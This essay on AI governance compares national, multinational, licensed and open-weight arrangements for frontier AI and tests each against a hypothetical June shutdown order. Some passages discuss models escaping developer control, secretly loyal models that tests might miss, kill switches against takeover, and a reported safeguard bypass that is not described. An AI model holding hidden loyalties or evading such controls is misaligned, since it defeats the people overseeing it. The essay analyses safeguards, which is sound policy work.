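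The UAE has bargained with energy and money. Varghese reports in *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains* that the State Department called it "an indispensable partner" when it joined Pax Silica in January. Its planned campus in Abu Dhabi would use five gigawatts, about twenty times as much as Béthune, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). In return, the UAE has accepted American limits on its dealings with China. It has gained a large stake in the hardware but still depends on American chips, and its users lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else. The case suggests that Washington rewards partners more for what they can supply than for being democracies, which is not how Amodei imagines his coalition.

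India has tried to keep more choices open. It joined Pax Silica in February and brought engineers, mineral refining and investment, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). It also promised light regulation, which has little downside now but could limit it later if an American model harmed Indian users. Carnegie expects American AI to compete in India with home-grown systems, and notes American worries about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology. India's market gives it leverage that the Netherlands lacks. American companies have a strong reason to lobby Washington against cutting India off, because they might never win back customers who switched to a Chinese or Indian model.

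## How could a country keep a lead without giving a few people exclusive control?

Allies bargain over American AI on terms that the United States could change. Washington could merge its AI companies, regulate them, share ownership with other countries or let the companies publish their models. Four tests help to compare these arrangements:

1. Does it keep a lead over rivals?
2. Does it limit misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states?
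3. Does it divide power, so that no small group decides alone who uses the best AI?
4. Would it survive a leader who wanted to remove it?

The answer to the last question depends on whose help the leader would need. A president can abandon a voluntary agreement without anyone's help but needs Congress to repeal a law. Nobody can recall a model that other people have already downloaded.

### One national project

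Some people want the government to merge the leading American AI companies into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could do nearly all the work people do. The main arguments for a merger are that it would end the race between American companies and make model weights harder to steal.

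Without a domestic race, a single project would have less reason to skip tests, and fewer developers could build a system that escapes control. But regulation could restrain separate companies too, and teams inside one project might still race each other. Competition can even improve safety, because companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

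A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, spies might find more ways in through its staff and buildings than they would at several smaller companies. Forethought concludes that a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying and would try harder. The government could also impose strict security on several companies without merging them.

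It is unclear whether merging American AI companies into one project would extend the country's lead. Combining their chips should speed up the work, and a longer lead would leave more time for caution. But America's large advantage in chips has so far brought only a small lead in models, so combining the chips might achieve less than expected. A merged project could also become more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own companies in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. And a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

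The strongest argument against a merger is that it would concentrate power, because it would remove the project's competitors and tie the project closely to the president. As partial remedies, Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and forbidding the project by law from lobbying or investing in the media. But competition forces companies to sell good products to survive, while a monopoly would do so only as long as its rules required it. Forethought has not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules. Its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain.

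A single project also offers the least protection against a hostile leader. The June order at least reached Anthropic as a letter, which the company could make public. In a national project, an official could restrict a model by telling a subordinate to do it, and outsiders might never hear of it.

### Nationalisation from the left

In 2026 some of the loudest calls for public ownership came from the left, and they were more about wealth and jobs than about China. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of half their stock, in shares. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders values at about $7 trillion (The Next Web, 2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, so that the public would own half of the AI business only. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders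 Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*, Sanders wants AI to benefit humanity, not only the richest people.

Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further, on the grounds that executives can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair if they are right that AI will destroy many livelihoods. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

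One objection is that the public would share in large losses. Fortune (2026) called a government stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". Sanders replied that the public could not lose money because it would get the shares without buying them, according to a later Fortune report (2026). The government would pay nothing for the shares, but owning half of a company would give it a reason to rescue the company if it failed, and to approve a risky model that would raise the value of its shares.

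Owning half the shares would not necessarily bring control either. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, so a fund holding half the ordinary stock would have about 25 per cent, unless Congress overrode the company's rules. Sanders's plan would therefore affect profits more than control. Full nationalisation would transfer control, but it would put the companies under the kind of official control that produced the June order. An independent public corporation with its own charter would be safer than a government department, though it would still be a single project.

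### Competing companies under the FRONTIER Act

A country could instead keep several companies in competition and set limits by law. The most developed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of an earlier draft the two had negotiated for months. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to support that draft.

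The Act described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) would license the outside organisations that inspect the largest developers. A company would not need permission to release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could stop one in an emergency. A developer's duties would grow with its size.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
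| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Give a licensed inspector access to unredacted records at any time |

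Inspectors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a loose standard, since a model that might cure several diseases could pass despite a considerable chance of causing disaster. An inspector that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The power to restrict internal use would cover models that customers never see, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

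The threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves out some very capable models. By Epoch's rough estimates, it would cover Grok 4 but not GPT-5 or Kimi K2 Thinking. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below it, and only Congress could bring them back under the law. The Act could also do little about copies of Chinese open-weight models already downloaded.

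Other proposals differ mainly in whether the government can block a release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make the most powerful developers submit models for government testing before releasing them. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI's later federal blueprint would require testing by CAISI, the government's testing body, but CAISI could not block a release, and a company could release its model if the tests ran past a deadline. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI's staffing would limit how well such a requirement works. If CAISI could test two models a quarter and companies finished four, two might be released without a completed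 test.

A president could not repeal the FRONTIER Act alone but could weaken it through appointments. The Commerce Secretary, whom the president chooses, would appoint the official who licenses the inspectors and can revoke their licences. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful federal activity, so the Act would do little about a government that misused AI in ways the law allowed. The Act's best protection is that state attorneys general could enforce many of its penalties themselves, so California, for example, could still sue if the Justice Department ignored a favoured company's violations.

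States could also pass stronger laws, if Congress lets them. The July version of the Act would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive. But a president can still pressure a state legislature before it acts. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI transparency bill, which died there.

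The new Congress will probably take up frontier AI legislation. Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the two thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory safety rules but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

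### What Anthropic proposes

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for the four dangers that Amodei named that month and publish a risk report at least every six months.

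An outside evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the company's most capable models and publish its own review. It could also criticise the company's redactions. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in important cases.

The framework leaves open how the government should block a dangerous model. In one version, an agency could act only if the developer had skipped a required step, the evaluation was inadequate, or the developer or the evaluator had found a significant catastrophic risk. The agency could not act on its own opinion of the danger. In another version, it would have to persuade a court. Either rule would make it harder for officials to punish a critic, but also harder to stop a model whose danger the evaluator had missed.

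By October Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill under which only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge would have to find an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. These grounds do not include automated AI research, which is on the June list.

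After what happened in June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in making suspensions harder to order. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the threshold is high and that the company wrote rules it would have to follow itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Ackerman argues more harshly that Anthropic would let a model kill up to 50 people. This is overstated, because the threshold governs when the government may shut a model down and does not make smaller harms legal. But the criticism does point to a real gap, because victims could be compensated afterwards but the government could not use this power to stop a model that is likely to kill thirty people.

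### Limits from the Constitution

An American licensing law also has to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s the programmer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech, but the case ended without a Supreme Court ruling. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model, and text that people produce with its help, but not the model's weights.

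In law, a prior restraint is a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Mark and Scher explain that a licensing system can still be lawful if it has clear standards, officials decide promptly, courts can review refusals, and the government has to justify them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure comes close to meeting all four conditions, but the White House's list of trusted partners does not, because its criteria are secret.

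The government would find it much harder to classify AI research, because it would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A court accepted such an argument in 1979, when a magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar details. Mark and Scher also argue that agencies need new authority from Congress before they can license AI, and that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules. The best score on Epoch's index rises about seven points in that time, which is more than the gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

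### Does licensing protect incumbents?

Critics of licensing say it helps the companies already leading. An audit that OpenAI can easily afford could ruin a start-up, and a company with many lobbyists can shape what the auditors look for. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act answer that it covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models.

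This answer is convincing about cost, since a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an inspector. It is less convincing about influence. The largest companies will know most about the tests and will help to write them, and inspectors might come to treat the incumbents' methods as the only safe ones. The Act would require inspectors to show that they are independent of the industry, and Congress's auditors would check each year whether they still were. A licensing law would protect incumbents more if it made compliance a defence against lawsuits, and Anthropic's framework advises against such a defence.

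A law of this kind should hurt the American lead very little, since it mainly adds inspections to work the companies already do. It does much to divide power by keeping several companies independent of one another and of the government, though it would do less if those companies merged or began to follow the same official's private requests.

### The Intelsat model

Amodei's coalition of democracies has no rule for making joint decisions, but Intelsat, an earlier international project, had one. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a Forethought paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system.

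Members put in capital and paid for the service. In return, they got a share of the earnings, access to the technology, and contracts for their companies where price and quality were competitive. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. But important decisions needed a further 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed votes from some European members. If members still disagreed after 60 days, a further 8.5 points were enough for some decisions, so the Europeans could not block those forever.

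Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The United States had the technology to build a system alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it accepted losing influence later in exchange for a quick start.

MacAskill based a draft treaty on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and members would need the project's approval for any very large training run of their own.

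The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that follow the project's rules, including those that do not join, would get 10 per cent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Countries that followed the rules without joining would also get cheap hosted access and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI.

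The United States could make most decisions alone, because they would need only a simple majority and it would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The vote requirement may be weaker than it looks, because companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to meet the requirement alone. The founder requirement is a more reliable check, because the United States would need five other founders to agree.

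The treaty also includes physical checks in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, and leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. This would protect a stored copy better than a running one, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. An American president who sent troops to the American data centres might try to disable the kill switches first.

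MacAskill wants an international project to pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which could give it a longer lead than any one company. It could use part of that lead to proceed more cautiously. But nine governments would probably decide slowly and give spies more targets. It is also unclear why the United States would join. Intelsat needed ground stations in other countries, whereas an American AI company can serve a French hospital from a data center in Virginia. The United States does need Dutch chipmaking machines and chips made in Asia, and MacAskill suggests that the countries supplying them form a group before they negotiate.

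MacAskill tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. The worry about concentrated power seems justified, because the project would divide power among governments but remove competition between developers, so a customer it refused would have nowhere else to go. France would not be a founder, and the hospital in Lyon would depend on a vote in which the French government had a small share. Still, a president who wanted to take over would have to defeat eight other governments, Congress and the courts, which makes this arrangement safer than a national project.

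### Publishing the weights

Open weights spread power more widely than any committee could, because nobody can cut off the people who have copies. Outsiders can also study the weights for hidden loyalties and run the model without telling anyone what they asked it.

The same freedom is also the argument against open models. Leicht points out that anyone with the weights can train a model to ignore its safeguards. By his account, officials accepted the release of Fable 5 only after Anthropic showed how a separate system would block dangerous requests, and no such system can protect a model on someone else's computer. A company also cannot withdraw an open model after discovering that it helps people make biological weapons.

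Publishing the weights of the best American model would immediately end the American lead in models, although the United States would still have more chips to run them. Open weights also help ordinary people less than their supporters hope, because people who already had data centres would gain the most. And publishing one model would not guarantee access to the next, which a government could order companies to keep closed.

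One compromise is to publish models after a delay. With a lead of three to five months, an American company that published a model a year after launching it would probably be releasing something no better than what China already had. The United States would lose little of its lead, and allies and small companies would have a fallback that Washington could not switch off. The delay would also give people time to fix flaws in software. It would not help against biological weapons, because people would not become immune to them during that year.

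Leicht would accept considerably more misuse in exchange for wider access to AI, but he doubts that this argument will persuade a frightened government. He suggests research into removing dangerous abilities from a model so thoroughly that users cannot easily train them back in. If that worked, companies could safely publish the weights of many more models. Until then, publishing weights is a good way to share older models but is dangerous for the newest ones.

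### Equal AI for courts, legislatures and citizens

Some safeguards would help under any of these arrangements. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI that officials may use in that action. He suggests adding this right to the laws on fair procedure or to the constitutional right to a lawyer.

A right to use the same model would have to include computing time, perhaps with a public budget like the one for defence lawyers. Otherwise, a tax office could run 10,000 copies for a month against a taxpayer who could afford one copy for a day. Congress and the courts need the same protection, since they cannot check a president whose advisers are far more capable than theirs. A law could require any company that supplies a model to the executive to offer it to the other two branches on the same day. They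 could use it over the internet, so the weights would not have to be stored in more places where they could be stolen.

For armed forces, the main safeguard is to buy from several suppliers. If three unconnected companies each controlled a third of an army's autonomous weapons, a plotter who had corrupted one company would face the other two thirds of the weapons. This works only if the companies' products run on different underlying models. It also would not stop a president who can order all three companies to obey, which is why Amodei wants such weapons to be subject to courts and legislation as well as to commanders.

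### Audits and whistleblowers

Inspectors need a legal mandate to look for hidden loyalties, and the current proposals mostly do not give them one. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts "unauthorized" changes to a model's weights as a safety incident, and Anthropic's framework uses similar words. If a chief executive ordered engineers to make a model secretly loyal, the change would presumably be authorized and so fall outside that definition. A better law would name hidden loyalties as a danger in themselves and require companies to record who changed a model's training and why. Inspectors would need those records because tests might not reveal a well-hidden loyalty.

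Employees may notice problems that inspectors miss. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous channels for reporting concerns and ban retaliation and contracts that forbid such reports. Its October draft also covers whistleblowers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, but Trahan's July summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention them. Leicht wants the protection to include people who work where AI companies and the military overlap. They could go to prison for talking to a journalist about classified work, so they would need to be able to report to someone outside the executive branch who has a security clearance, such as a congressional committee.

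Decisions about early access need rules too. Officials could publish their criteria for trusted partners, give reasons for a refusal within a fixed time, and let an independent body hear appeals. They could still keep the tests of a model's hacking ability secret. Anthropic's framework says regulators must not favour a developer for reasons unrelated to safety. That principle could also apply to customers, so a French water company with good security would qualify on the same terms as an American one.

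### The June order under these rules

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force on 12 June and Amazon had reported the same method of bypassing the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to make a preliminary finding that the models presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. He could have asked Anthropic's licensed inspector, which would already have had access to the company's records, to check Amazon's report over the weekend. Rasser's main complaint was that nobody had a standard way to check such a report.

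Lutnick would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the fault, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. His order would have had to state the reasons for it and what Anthropic must do to have it lifted, and Congress would have received a copy. Anthropic could have demanded a quick hearing, where Lutnick would have had to justify the order, and could then have gone to court. If other companies' models had the same weakness, as Anthropic said, Lutnick would have had to explain why he had stopped only Anthropic's.

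The Act's time limits would have made no difference, because a provisional order can last 45 days and the real shutdown ended after 18. The requirement to give reasons would have mattered more. Lutnick could hardly have justified an order that applied only to foreigners, since an American could have used the same trick. A hospital in Lyon might still have lost Fable 5 for some days, but it would have been no more likely to lose access than a hospital in Chicago.

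Under Anthropic's October draft, Lutnick would have had to ask a judge. A judge who saw only Amazon's unpublished claim would probably have refused, and the models would have stayed on. That would have been a good result if the weakness was as minor as Anthropic said, but if it was serious, attackers would have had extra hours or days to use it.

Under either law, Lutnick could still have avoided the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act is the only route for restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but his June letter relied on export law and the threat from foreign military intelligence, so he could have sent it without following the new procedure. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the same safeguards to export orders that cut off hosted models. It would also have to address officials' private requests, such as the one that held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, perhaps by requiring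 officials to report each one to Congress within a few days.

Under MacAskill's project, Washington would have needed five other founders to agree before withdrawing a model, if that counted as a major decision. Britain would have had a say, but France probably would not. If the weights had been open, no one could have switched the model off, whether or not Amazon was right about the danger.

None of these arrangements passes every test. Competing companies under a strong statute come closest. They would keep most of the present lead, and a political leader who wanted exclusive control would have to overcome Congress, the courts, the states and several companies. Publishing older models after a delay would add some protection if those checks failed.

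| Arrangement | Keeps a lead? | Limits misuse? | Divides power? | Survives a hostile leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | Unclear | Yes, against most outsiders | No | No |
| Half public ownership | Probably little change | Little change | Profits more than control | Weakly |
| Competing companies under a statute | Mostly | Partly | Yes, while they stay independent | Partly, with help from courts and states |
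| Multinational project | Perhaps a longer one, if it forms | Yes, if its security holds | Among governments only | Better than a national project, but untested |
| Open weights for the newest models | No | No | Yes, among those with chips | Yes for published models, no for later ones |
| Open weights after a year | Mostly | Partly, but not for biology | Somewhat | Yes for published models, no for later ones |
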